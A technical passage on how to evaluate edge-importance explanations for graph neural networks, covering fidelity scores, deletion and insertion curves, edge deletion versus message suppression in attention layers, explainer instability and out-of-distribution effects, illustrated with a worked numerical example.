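A tester can avoid choosing a size by testing all of them. For a deletion curve, the tester removes edges one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with no edges and adds them in the same order. On a large graph, each step usually removes or adds a fixed percentage of the edges.

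The area under each curve summarises it in one number. If $F_k$ is the output after $k$ of $n$ steps, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F_{k-1}+F_k}{2}.$$

A good ranking makes the output drop sharply early in the deletion test and recover early in the insertion test, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better. After $k$ deletions, the output has fallen by the Fid+ of the top $k$ edges, and after $k$ insertions, it is still below its original value by their Fid−. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) uses the same pair of curves for images.

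The table shows the results of both tests on the running example, again with message suppression. The last row is the average over all six possible orders, which is what many random orders would give.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (highest attention weight first) | 0.739, 0.671, −0.075, 0 | 0.322 | 0.417 |
| b, a, c (highest contribution first) | 0.739, −0.007, −0.075, 0 | 0.096 | 0.643 |
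| c, b, a (lowest attention weight first) | 0.739, 0.814, 0.068, 0 | 0.417 | 0.322 |
| Random | 0.739, 0.493, 0.246, 0 | 0.370 | 0.370 |

The random order shows how much of the fall comes simply from removing edges. The attention order does slightly better than random, mainly because it correctly places c last. But its first deletion barely changes the output, and two of the six possible orders have a lower deletion area.

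Removing edges in lowest-first order tests whether the low-scoring edges are unimportant. If they are, removing them first should preserve the output for as long as possible, so the area should be well above the random one. For attention weights, it is only 0.047 above random. For contributions, removing c, then a, then b gives an area of 0.643, which is 0.273 above random.

Lowest-first deletion adds no evidence to the insertion test, because both tests go through the same subgraphs in opposite orders. Deleting c leaves a and b, and then deleting b leaves only a. Insertion in attention order starts with a and then adds b. Both areas are therefore 0.417.

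In this example, even the insertion test adds no information to the deletion test, because the two areas always sum to 0.739. The sum is constant because the network has one layer whose output is a plain sum. The tests can disagree when edges interact. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the network's prediction, adding one group restores the prediction, but deleting one changes nothing until the other is also deleted.

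### Comparing scores with the effects of single edges

Deletion curves depend mostly on the order of the edges. A more detailed test removes one edge at a time, restores it before removing the next, and correlates the effect of each removal with the edge's score. A correlation near 1 is good, a value near 0 means the scores are uninformative, and a negative value means that high-scoring edges tend to matter less. Randomly assigned scores should average close to 0, and reversing the ranking reverses the sign of a rank correlation.

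The result depends on which correlation the tester uses and whether the effects keep their sign. In the running example, the weights are 0.676, 0.249 and 0.075, and the effects on the target logit are 0.068, 0.746 and −0.075. The rank correlation is 0.5, while the linear correlation is −0.08. If the tester ignores the sign of the effects, c moves ahead of a in the ranking by effect, and the rank correlation falls to −0.5. Three edges are far too few for a meaningful correlation, but the same choices arise in any graph. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a test that uses signed effects gives them a lower score when they rank an edge that reduces the output above an edge that has no effect.

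Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, set a stricter standard by treating each score as a prediction of how much the output will change. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\big(\Phi^\top\varepsilon - (F(x) - F(x-\varepsilon))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ is the input, $\varepsilon$ is a random change to it and $\Phi$ contains the scores. Lower is better. If each change removes one edge, the measure is the average squared gap between an edge's score and its effect. For the attention weights in the example, it is 0.213, mostly because the weight of a implies a change of 0.676 and the actual change is 0.068. For the contributions, it is zero. Attention weights were never meant to predict changes in a logit, so this test can fail them for their scale even when their order is right.

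Wang and colleagues also proved that the output of a convolutional graph network with more than one layer is not locally linear in its edges, so a fixed score per edge cannot predict the effect of every combination of changes. Their method, KEC, fits a more flexible function and was up to a thousand times more faithful than earlier methods by this measure. KEC had an advantage in that comparison because its parameters are fitted to minimise the same quantity.

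Testing edges one at a time can also miss evidence that several edges share. If a molecule has two interchangeable nitro groups, removing any one bond may not change the model's output. A method that scores each bond by this effect would then correlate perfectly with the measured effects while giving both groups a score of zero.

### Logit, margin or probability

All these tests require a single number for the output. The target logit measures the evidence for one class, but the network's choice also depends on the other classes. The margin takes them into account by subtracting the highest other logit from the target logit. The target class's probability also takes them into account, but it barely changes when the network is very certain.

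Suppose, as before, that the three messages have the values 0.5, −1 and 0 for a second class. Its logit is 0.089, the margin is 0.650, and the probability of the first class is 0.657. Removing each edge alone by message suppression has these effects, with a positive number for a fall:

| Edge removed | Fall in target logit | Fall in margin | Fall in probability | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
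| a | 0.068 | −0.271 | −0.058 | no |
| b | 0.746 | 0.995 | 0.242 | yes |
| c | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.017 | no |

Edge a supports the second class more than the first, so removing it lowers the target logit but makes the network more confident in its prediction. Edge a ranks as the second most important edge when importance is measured by the logit, but as the least important when it is measured by the margin or the probability.

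Whether the attention weights do better than a random order depends on whether the deletion curve records the target logit or its probability. With the logit, attention order has an area of 0.322, which is better than the random order's 0.370. With the probability, attention order has an area of 0.592, which is worse than the random order's 0.576. The probability curves end at 0.5 instead of 0 because two equal logits give each class half of the probability. Logit and probability areas are on different scales, so the 0.592 and 0.322 for attention order are not directly comparable.

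The margin is better for explaining why the network predicted one class rather than another. The target logit is better for the narrower question of which edges added to the evidence for a class. If a paper does not state which one it used, its results can be interpreted either way.

### The same names for different tests

Readers also have to check what each author means by "fidelity", because two surveys attach the same signs to opposite tests. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe Fidelity+ as gradually adding the highest-scoring features to an empty input, and Fidelity− as removing edges in order of importance. They credit both definitions to the 2020 survey, but in that survey the plus sign stands for removal and the minus sign for keeping only the explanation.

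Other papers use names without the signs. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) calls the fall in confidence after removal "fidelity". *GStarX* (2022), which explains predictions with ideas from game theory, pairs fidelity with "inverse fidelity". *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) subtracts the absolute change from 1 and calls the result "faithfulness".

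| Source | Name of the score | What the tester does | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) | Fidelity+ | removes the explanation | high |
| Dai and colleagues | Fidelity+ | adds features to an empty input | fast rise |
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) | Fidelity− | keeps only the explanation | low |
| Dai and colleagues | Fidelity− | removes edges in order | fast fall |
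| Bajaj and colleagues | Fidelity | removes the explanation | high |
| *GStarX* | Inverse fidelity | keeps only the explanation | low |
| Amara and colleagues | Faithfulness | keeps only the explanation | close to 1 |

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* uses different names. Its probability of necessity is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, which equals the accuracy version of Fid+ measured against the network's own predictions. Its probability of sufficiency is the share that stay the same when only the explanation is kept, which equals one minus the corresponding Fid−.

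Papers that use the same name and formula for a fidelity score may still remove parts of the graph in different ways. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced SubgraphX, computed fidelity by setting the features of the highlighted nodes to zero, because deleting the nodes would significantly change the graph's structure. Bajaj and colleagues objected that the edges of these nodes can still pass messages. In a two-layer network, for example, a node whose features were set to zero can collect information from its neighbours in the first layer and pass it on in the second. When Bajaj and colleagues instead blocked the messages on the highlighted edges, SubgraphX's score dropped significantly.

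### Combining necessity and sufficiency

GraphFramEx merges the two fidelity scores into one, the characterization score. It is the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fid−}}}.$$

A higher score is better. The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ let a user favour necessity or sufficiency, and equal weights give an ordinary harmonic mean. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so an explanation scores well only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

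A simpler combination is Fid+ minus Fid−, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, list among the standard measures. The choice between the two can decide whether a method beats chance. Applied to the average scores for BA-2Motifs in the first table, with equal weights, the two formulas give:

| Method | Fid+ minus Fid− | Characterization score |
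|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.049 | 0.475 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.037 | 0.481 |
| PGExplainer | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| SubgraphX | 0.796 | 0.897 |

PGExplainer scores better than random on the difference but much worse than random on the harmonic mean. Its explanations are almost perfectly sufficient but rarely necessary for the network's prediction.

If a molecule has two interchangeable nitro groups, a subgraph that contains only one of them has a Fid+ and a characterization score of about 0. Only an explanation with both groups scores well. This is reasonable for a chemist who wants to know everything that makes the molecule look toxic, but harsh on a method designed to find the smallest sufficient subgraph.

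The formula also assumes that both inputs lie between 0 and 1. When removing the explanation makes the network more confident, as with edge a, Fid+ is negative and the harmonic mean has no sensible interpretation. GInX-Eval uses absolute values, which avoids negative numbers but treats a rise in confidence the same as a fall.

GStarX's combined score accounts for the size of the explanation. It multiplies Fid+ by the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out and Fid− by the share it keeps, reverses the sign of the second product, rescales both to a range from 0 to 1, and takes their harmonic mean. For an explanation that keeps 30% of the graph, a perfect result (Fid+ of 1, Fid− of 0) scores 0.63 and a complete failure (Fid+ of 0, Fid− of 1) scores 0.41. The characterization score would be 1 for the perfect result and 0 for the failure, so a difference of 0.05 is much more substantial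 in GStarX's score.

GraphFramEx compared methods on node classification and found that the best ones on artificial graphs were not the best on real graphs. Personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, did best on the common artificial benchmarks. A simple gradient method did best on more complex graphs with informative node features. PageRank does not use the trained network at all, so its success suggests that those benchmarks mostly reward selecting nodes close to the target.

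### Comparison with planted answers

Explanations can also be tested on artificial benchmarks, whose designers know which edges determine each label. The standard example is BA-Shapes, a random graph of 300 nodes to which its designers attached 80 house-shaped motifs of five nodes each. The network must predict whether a node belongs to the base graph and, if not, its position in its house. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is the six edges of that house.

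Most papers report the AUC (also written AUROC), which requires no cutoff, as Miao and colleagues did for GSAT. If a node's computation graph has the six correct edges and four incorrect ones, and one incorrect edge scores highest while the other three score lowest, a correct edge outranks an incorrect one in 18 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* instead compares the explanation subgraph with the correct subgraph by intersection over union, the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. If six edges are highlighted and four of them are among the six correct ones, the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

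Both measures test plausibility, not faithfulness. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) identifies five pitfalls that can make the comparison misleading.

One pitfall is that the network may predict some classes without any evidence for them. To tell houses from cycles in BA-2Motifs, it could detect only houses and otherwise output "cycle" because of its bias terms, which do not depend on the input. No edge of the cycle would then explain that label. Another pitfall is redundant evidence. If part of a house is enough for the network to recognise it, a faithful explanation may omit edges labelled correct in the benchmark.

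The planted answer can also be so easy to find that an explainer can identify it without using the network, as PageRank's results suggest. The remaining two pitfalls concern the network itself. It may be too inaccurate to have learned the intended rule, like the plain GIN on Spurious-Motif, or its architecture may favour a different rule that gives the same labels.

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these problems: Infection, Community and Saturation. The evaluation on Infection, the dataset used in the GAtt example, excludes nodes with more than one shortest path to an infected node. Each remaining node has one path as its answer, and no other path provides the same evidence.

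On BA-Shapes, a method that scores well on plausibility can have lower fidelity than a random selection. In the 2020 survey's experiments, a gradient-based method called GNN-GI matched the planted houses with an accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.715 for PGExplainer. But GNN-GI's Fid+ was 0.172, compared with 0.188 for a random selection and 0.202 for PGExplainer.

Amara and colleagues tested the planted answers as if an explainer had produced them. They also included an inverse explainer, which gives high scores to exactly the wrong edges. On MNISTbin, a set of graphs made from handwritten digits, the inverse explainer had by far the best faithfulness score and the worst AUC. On BA-2Motifs, random scores had the best faithfulness. Amara and colleagues attribute such results to the test, in which the network receives graphs unlike those it was trained on.

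Mask size may also be part of the reason. Amara and colleagues kept only the top ten edges for the real explainers, but used the complete planted, inverse and random masks. An inverse mask keeps everything outside the planted answer, which is often most of the graph, and a network usually makes much the same prediction from most of a graph as from all of it.

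## What removing an edge does inside an attention layer

The fidelity scores and deletion curves for the running example relied on message suppression, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. A tester could equally delete the edge from the graph. In an attention layer, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edge.

### Three ways to remove an edge

Edge a has the largest attention weight in the example, 0.676, but a message value of only 0.1. Suppressing its message lowers the target logit slightly, from 0.739 to 0.671. Structural deletion removes the edge before the softmax, so b and c share all the weight. Most of it goes to b, whose message value is 3, and the target logit rises to 2.074. A third operation, score-zeroing, keeps the edge but sets its attention score to zero before the softmax.

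| Operation on edge a | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.249 | 0.075 | 0.739 |
| Message suppression | 0.676, with a message of zero | 0.249 | 0.075 | 0.671 |
| Structural deletion | none | 0.769 | 0.231 | 2.074 |
| Score-zeroing | 0.220 | 0.599 | 0.180 | 1.639 |

After a deletion, the softmax redistributes the removed weight in proportion to the remaining weights, as *WISH* (2026) shows in a study of models that process images and text. Edges b and c together had a weight of 0.324, so each of their weights is divided by 0.324, and b still has about 3.3 times the weight of c.

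This gives a simple formula for how far the output of a single layer falls when a tester removes edge $i$, provided at least one other edge remains:

$$\text{suppression: } \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \text{deletion: } \alpha_i\,(x_i - \bar x_{-i}).$$

As in the gradient formula for masks, $\bar x_{-i}$ is the weighted average of the other message values. Deleting an edge has the same effect as replacing its message with this average, whereas suppressing the edge replaces its message with zero. For edge a, the average is 2.074, far above the edge's own value of 0.1.

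The next table shows how much the target logit falls when a tester removes each edge on its own. A negative number means the logit rises.

| Edge removed | Message suppression | Structural deletion | Score-zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.068 | −1.335 | −0.900 |
| b | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.422 |
| c | −0.075 | −0.141 | 0.028 |

Suppression and deletion give b nearly the same score because the average of the other two messages happens to be near zero. But a ranks second by suppression and last by deletion. Fid− can differ just as much between the two methods. If the explanation is b alone, suppressing the other messages gives a Fid− of −0.007. Deleting the other edges gives b a weight of 1 and raises the logit to 3, so Fid− is −2.261.

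An edge can therefore matter mainly because it takes weight away from others. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), which introduced GraphMask, describes many edges as possibly "superfluous for all purposes other than normalization". It warns that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few, so GraphMask masks messages and leaves the edges in place. Edge a is close to such a case, since its message adds little but its presence keeps b's weight low.

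In a deeper network, the operation that changes one layer's output more may not change the final output more. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared the same two kinds of operation in a transformer that controls a robot. One masks the score of the marker at the start of the input, which redistributes the marker's weight. The other sets the marker's value to zero. Masking changed the attention layer's immediate output more on average, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations.

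### The trouble with setting a score to zero

Shin and colleagues used score-zeroing to test GAtt, the method that multiplies attention weights along the paths to the target node. They call the operation attention reduction and apply it to one edge at a time. They chose it because it avoids the problems with two alternatives. Deleting an edge may produce a graph unlike those in training, and masking a weight after the softmax leaves weights that no longer sum to one, which never happens in a normal run of the network.

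However, an edge whose score is set to zero keeps some weight, because the exponential of zero is 1. If its score was negative, it gains weight. Raising edge c's score from −0.2 to zero increases its weight from 0.075 to 0.090, and the target logit falls from 0.739 to 0.711 because c's message is negative. The test would count c as evidence for the class, although both suppression and deletion show that c lowers the logit.

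The result also depends on a constant that has no effect on the prediction. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it changes what zeroing one of them does:

| Scores of a, b and c | Original weight of a | Weight of a after zeroing its score | Target logit after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 11, 9.8 | 0.676 | 0.00001 | 2.074 |
| 2, 1, −0.2 | 0.676 | 0.220 | 1.639 |
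| −8, −9, −10.2 | 0.676 | 0.9998 | 0.100 |

Setting an edge's score to zero before the softmax nearly deletes the edge when the other scores are large and positive, but gives it almost all the weight when they are large and negative. Two layers with identical attention weights and messages can therefore get very different test results. A paper that uses score-zeroing should at least report the range of the scores, and its results are better described as sensitivity to a change in attention than as the effect of removing an edge.

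### What the software does

Many researchers run these tests with a library, whose code determines which operation they use. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph neural networks, *gatv2_conv* computes the softmax over all incoming edges before it forms any messages, and *message_passing* then multiplies each message by its mask value. A mask value of zero therefore suppresses the message without changing the other attention weights in that layer.

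Weights in later layers can still change, because the second layer computes its attention scores from vectors that the suppression has already altered. Its softmax still includes every edge. Keeping the original weights in all layers would require storing them and reusing them in the second run.

The library's fidelity scores work the same way. Its documentation describes Fid+ as removing the explanation from the graph, but the source code for *fidelity* replaces each mask value $m$ with $1-m$ and makes a masked prediction. Debian's copy of *explainer.py* shows that this prediction uses the complete list of edges. The mask also remains soft unless the user sets a threshold, so an edge with a mask value of 0.7 still passes 30% of its message after it is supposedly removed.

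Suppression and deletion also leave different weights on self-loops, which PyTorch Geometric does not mask when the layer adds them itself. If a node's self-loop has a weight of 0.25 and a tester removes all the node's other incoming edges, suppression keeps the weight at 0.25, so the node receives a quarter of its own message, while deletion raises the weight to 1, so the node receives all of it.

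Some models use the mask both in the attention score and as a multiplier on the message. Bhattacharya and Manwani (2026) do this in *EdgeMask-DG*, where they train a graph attention network to cope with graphs whose structure differs from the training data. A mask value of zero removes an edge's message, but the edge still has a score, which counts in the softmax and lowers the other neighbours' weights. The paper describes such an edge as entirely suppressed. If a mask value of zero lowered a's score from 2 to 1 in the running example, b would get a weight of 0.435 and c a weight of 0.131. The target logit would be 1.173, which matches neither suppression nor deletion.

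### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro and colleagues worked out when a tester can ignore the difference between deletion and suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors:

- **Zero messages have no effect.** Adding a message of zero does not change the result of the aggregation. A sum meets this condition, but a mean does not. If the messages are 1, 3 and 5, deleting the last one gives a mean of 2, while setting it to zero gives 1.33.
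- **Coefficients do not depend on other edges.** The number that multiplies a message stays the same when other edges disappear.

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Neither operation changes the node features, so both runs start with the same vectors. If the vectors entering a layer are the same in both runs, the surviving messages and their coefficients are also the same, and the suppressed messages add nothing, so the vectors leaving the layer are the same too. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because an artificial layer can violate both in ways that cancel out.

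GIN meets both conditions. GCN fails the condition on coefficients because it normalises by degree. At a node with three neighbours, deleting one edge raises the weight of a remaining neighbour with no other edges from 0.354 to 0.408, while suppressing the message on that edge leaves the weight at 0.354. GATv2 and the original GAT fail the same condition because of their softmax.

For layers that add up their messages, the gap between the two operations at a node $v$ in the first layer is

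$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ contains the removed ones, $c_{uv}$ is the coefficient of an edge and $\psi_{uv}$ is its message before weighting. When a tester removes a in the running example, the weight of b increases by 0.5197 and that of c by 0.1565, so the gap is

$$0.5197 \times 3 - 0.1565 \times 1 = 1.403.$$

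This is the difference between 2.074 and 0.671. The gap would still be 1.403 if a's message value were 100 instead of 0.1, because the sum covers only the surviving edges. Larger changes in the coefficients also don't always produce a larger gap. If the coefficients of two messages, 1 and −1, both increase by 2, the changes cancel and the gap is 0, while a single message of 1 whose coefficient increases by 1 leaves a gap of 1.

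Di Mauro and colleagues checked the conditions on untrained networks by trying every possible set of removed edges in a small graph. These networks included two versions of GraphSAGE, another type of graph neural network, with the same parameters. One version used a sum and the other used a mean.

| Network | Zero messages have no effect | Coefficients independent of other edges | Largest gap in a logit |
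|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |

These are worst cases in random networks, so they show that a gap is possible but not how large it usually is after training.

### Building a ranking with one operation and testing it with the other

Explainers also alter edges when they compute their scores, so the choice between deletion and suppression applies to both the explainer and the test. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking does better when both use the same operation. Their explainer was Integrated Gradients, which gives every edge a gate, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. In the deletion version, the gate acts before the network computes its degrees or attention weights, while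 in the suppression version it multiplies the finished message.

They then tested both rankings with both operations. Each test removed up to half of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the fall in output. A larger area is better because the curve records the fall instead of the remaining output.

The running example can illustrate the design if the effects of removing single edges replace Integrated Gradients. Deletion ranks the edges b, c, a, and suppression ranks them b, a, c. Removing all three edges in these orders gives four areas:

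| Ranking | Tested by deletion | Tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Built with deletion (b, c, a) | 0.586 | 0.596 |
| Built with suppression (b, a, c) | 0.952 | 0.643 |

The suppression ranking does better in both tests. Deletion ranked *a* last because removing it from the complete graph raises the output. Once *b* is gone, however, removing *a* leaves only *c* and lowers the output to −1, a change that scores for single edges don't capture.

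Di Mauro and colleagues summarise such a table with two differences: the deletion ranking's advantage in the deletion test, here 0.586 − 0.952 = −0.367 (calculated before rounding), and the suppression ranking's advantage in the suppression test, here 0.048. Their sum, −0.319, is called the interaction. A positive interaction means that rankings have an advantage, on average, in the test that matches them, but each ranking does better than the other in its matching test only if both differences are positive.

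The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets, four of them artificial, and three types of network: GIN, GCN and GATv2. For each combination of dataset and network, the researchers trained 40 models, using ten random seeds for each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. GIN served as a control, and its largest gap in the target logit was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. The researchers excluded the models for Tox21 because they predicted the same class almost every time. This left eight datasets for GCN and three for GATv2.

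The interaction was positive in 10 of these 11 combinations, and in each of those 10 it was positive for all ten seeds. In nine combinations, each ranking did best on the test that used its own operation. The table includes all the GATv2 results, the GCN results on the same datasets, and the two exceptions.

| Dataset | Network | Advantage of deletion ranking, tested by deletion | Advantage of suppression ranking, tested by suppression | Interaction |
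|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

In Synth-Dist, an artificial dataset in which the label depends on the distance between two motifs, the suppression ranking did better on both tests, as in the running example. The result for BA-2Motifs is uncertain because its 95% interval, from −0.561 to 0.064, includes zero, and the interaction was 0.43 with two layers but −0.92 with four.

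Separately trained networks can have logits on different scales, so the smaller logit differences for GATv2 do not necessarily mean that attention networks are less sensitive to the choice.

The results also depended on whether an undirected edge was treated as one unit or two. The main experiment ranked and removed the two directions of an edge separately, so it could remove the message in one direction and leave the other. When the researchers added the two scores and removed both directions together, the interaction for BA-2Motifs changed from −0.263 to 0.332, with an interval from 0.177 to 0.488. All 11 combinations then had a positive interaction, and in all of them each ranking did best on its own test. The choice of output mattered less. The interaction was positive in nine combinations with the margin instead of the target logit, and in ten with the probability, though not the same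 ten.

The evidence for attention networks is still limited. All three GATv2 datasets are molecular, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from that of molecular graphs. It also doesn't test node classification, where a node can have hundreds of neighbours and deleting one edge may barely change the other weights. Di Mauro and colleagues chose the target logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run, and they acknowledge that their plan was not a clean preregistration. They do not treat a larger area as proof of a better explanation.

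### GNNExplainer and its unstable masks

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer. They first took the rankings that PyTorch Geometric's version produced by masking messages, and tested each one with both suppression and deletion. Measured on the target logit, the two operations gave clearly different areas in seven of the 11 combinations. The area was larger with suppression in five of these and with deletion in two. For GATv2, the difference was clear on only one of the three datasets, Mutagenicity, where it was small (0.019).

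Whether suppression or deletion gave the larger area could depend on the output measure. For GCN on BA-2Motifs, the area for suppression was larger by 0.363 with the target logit but smaller by 0.029 with the probability.

They also trained a second mask that acts before the network computes its degrees or attention weights. Each mask won the test that used its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations, compared with nine for Integrated Gradients. On the artificial dataset BA-MultiShapes, each mask lost the test that was expected to favour it.

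GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and different starts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. The main runs used 100 training steps and five starts per graph, but in a separate trial the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 steps. The results therefore describe these particular runs better than they describe the two operations in general, even though both kinds of mask began from the same random values.

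*GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of explainers, measured this instability by running each explainer three times on the same trained network. It kept the top ten edges from each run and divided the number of edges that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either run. GNNExplainer was the least stable of the five methods overall. Its scores ranged from 0.18 (about three of ten edges shared) on IMDB-B, a collection of social networks, to 0.80 (about nine of ten) on AIDS, a collection of molecules.

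Some of this overlap is due to chance. An average AIDS molecule has only 16 edges, so two random selections of ten edges would share about six. In an average IMDB-B graph, which has 97 edges, they would share about one. GNNExplainer was therefore more consistent than chance on both datasets, but far from reproducible on IMDB-B. RCExplainer, the method of Bajaj and colleagues, scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on IMDB-B.

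*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that labelled a film review as positive. The review says that the film will not win any Academy Awards but will "definitely win some hearts". One run of GNNExplainer selected that phrase as the explanation, and another selected "win academy awards", which comes from the part of the sentence that counts against the film.

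Both phrases could preserve the positive label, which is all the method's main objective requires. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require the selected subgraph to produce internal vectors similar to those of the original graph. *GNNX-BENCH* likewise found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed about the same when the selected edges changed. A stable fidelity score can thus hide that another run would have selected different edges. Testers should run the explainer from several random starts and report how much the selections overlap, as well as the average score.

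### Choosing an operation

Di Mauro and colleagues do not consider either deletion or suppression correct in general. The choice depends on what the user wants to know.

Structural deletion suits questions about a different input. If an analyst asks whether a person would still be refused a loan without a particular link in a social network, the GNN should process the graph without that link and recompute all its attention weights. The rise from 0.739 to 2.074 in the running example is then a real part of the answer. For molecules, however, deleting a bond can leave a chemically implausible structure, and the GNN's output for it may be hard to interpret.

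Message suppression suits questions about the computation that produced the original prediction. If a user sees a thick line from a and wants to know how much a's message added to the logit, the answer is 0.068. Deleting the edge would obscure this contribution by also increasing b's weight. One drawback of suppression is that a large attention weight on an empty message may never have occurred during training.

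Setting an edge's score to zero can show how sensitive a prediction is to the layer's scores, but it does not measure the effect of removing the edge or its message. Changing each score by the same small amount, one edge at a time, measures sensitivity to the scores without depending on an arbitrary zero.

When the question being asked does not determine whether to use deletion or suppression, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend testing with both. They also ask authors to state the operation, the output measure, the class being explained and whether the two directions of an edge count as one unit. One operation is enough for a GIN with a sum readout. For a graph attention network, an edge ranking that does well under only one operation supports a narrower claim about what the model uses.

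## Testing on graphs unlike the training data

Deleting edges or suppressing their messages makes the network process something that was not in its training data. Suppose a network labels a molecule mutagenic and an explainer highlights its nitro group. To compute Fid+, the tester deletes the group's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, leaving two loose oxygen atoms and a nitrogen with a single bond, which is not a possible molecule. If the network now predicts "harmless", the score is the same whether the nitro group was the reason for the original prediction or the network has no sound basis for classifying such a structure and would have predicted "harmless" after losing any two bonds.

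Researchers call the cut molecule an out-of-distribution graph. Fid− has the same problem, because it is computed by giving the network only the nitro group. Amara and colleagues examined the vectors that a GIN trained on MUTAG computed for such fragments. The vectors of fragments that explain why a molecule is toxic lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network labelled these fragments non-toxic, so a correct explanation can get a bad Fid−.

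A wrong explanation can also get a good score. For one molecule in MUTAG, Zheng and colleagues compared the planted answer with a misleading explanation ten edits away. The misleading explanation scored 0.727 on Fid+ minus Fid−, while the planted answer scored −0.008.

A simple way to check a network for this problem is to remove edges that should not matter and see whether its accuracy falls. Amara and colleagues did this with their inverse explainer, which ranks the edges outside the planted answer first. On MUTAG and on BA-HouseGrid, an artificial dataset in which each graph contains a house or a grid, accuracy fell even though the graphs still contained the evidence for the label.

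### Removing a small random share of the edges

Robust Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, keeps the test graphs close to the originals. The network stays as it is, and only the amount removed changes:

1. For Fid+, remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% and record the fall in the predicted probability.
2. For Fid−, keep the whole explanation and each of the other edges with a probability of 90%, and record the fall again.
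3. Repeat both steps 50 times and average the results.

If $E_\alpha$ selects each edge with probability $\alpha$, the two scores for a graph $G$ with explanation $S$ are

$$\text{Fid+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_y(G) - p_y(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \text{Fid−}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_y(G) - p_y(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S))\big].$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary fidelity scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, nothing changes in the graph, so both scores are always zero.

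The method assumes that a network becomes unreliable gradually as graphs become less typical. In their proof, Zheng and colleagues set the chance that the network agrees with an ideal classifier to $(1/(d+1))^\delta$, where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical one. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the chance is 93% for a difference of one edge and 79% for a difference of ten.

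The scores were tested on planted answers damaged by removing some correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage grows. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the distance from the planted answer, where −1 is ideal for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are node classification tasks on a tree with cycles and small grids attached, respectively.

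| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

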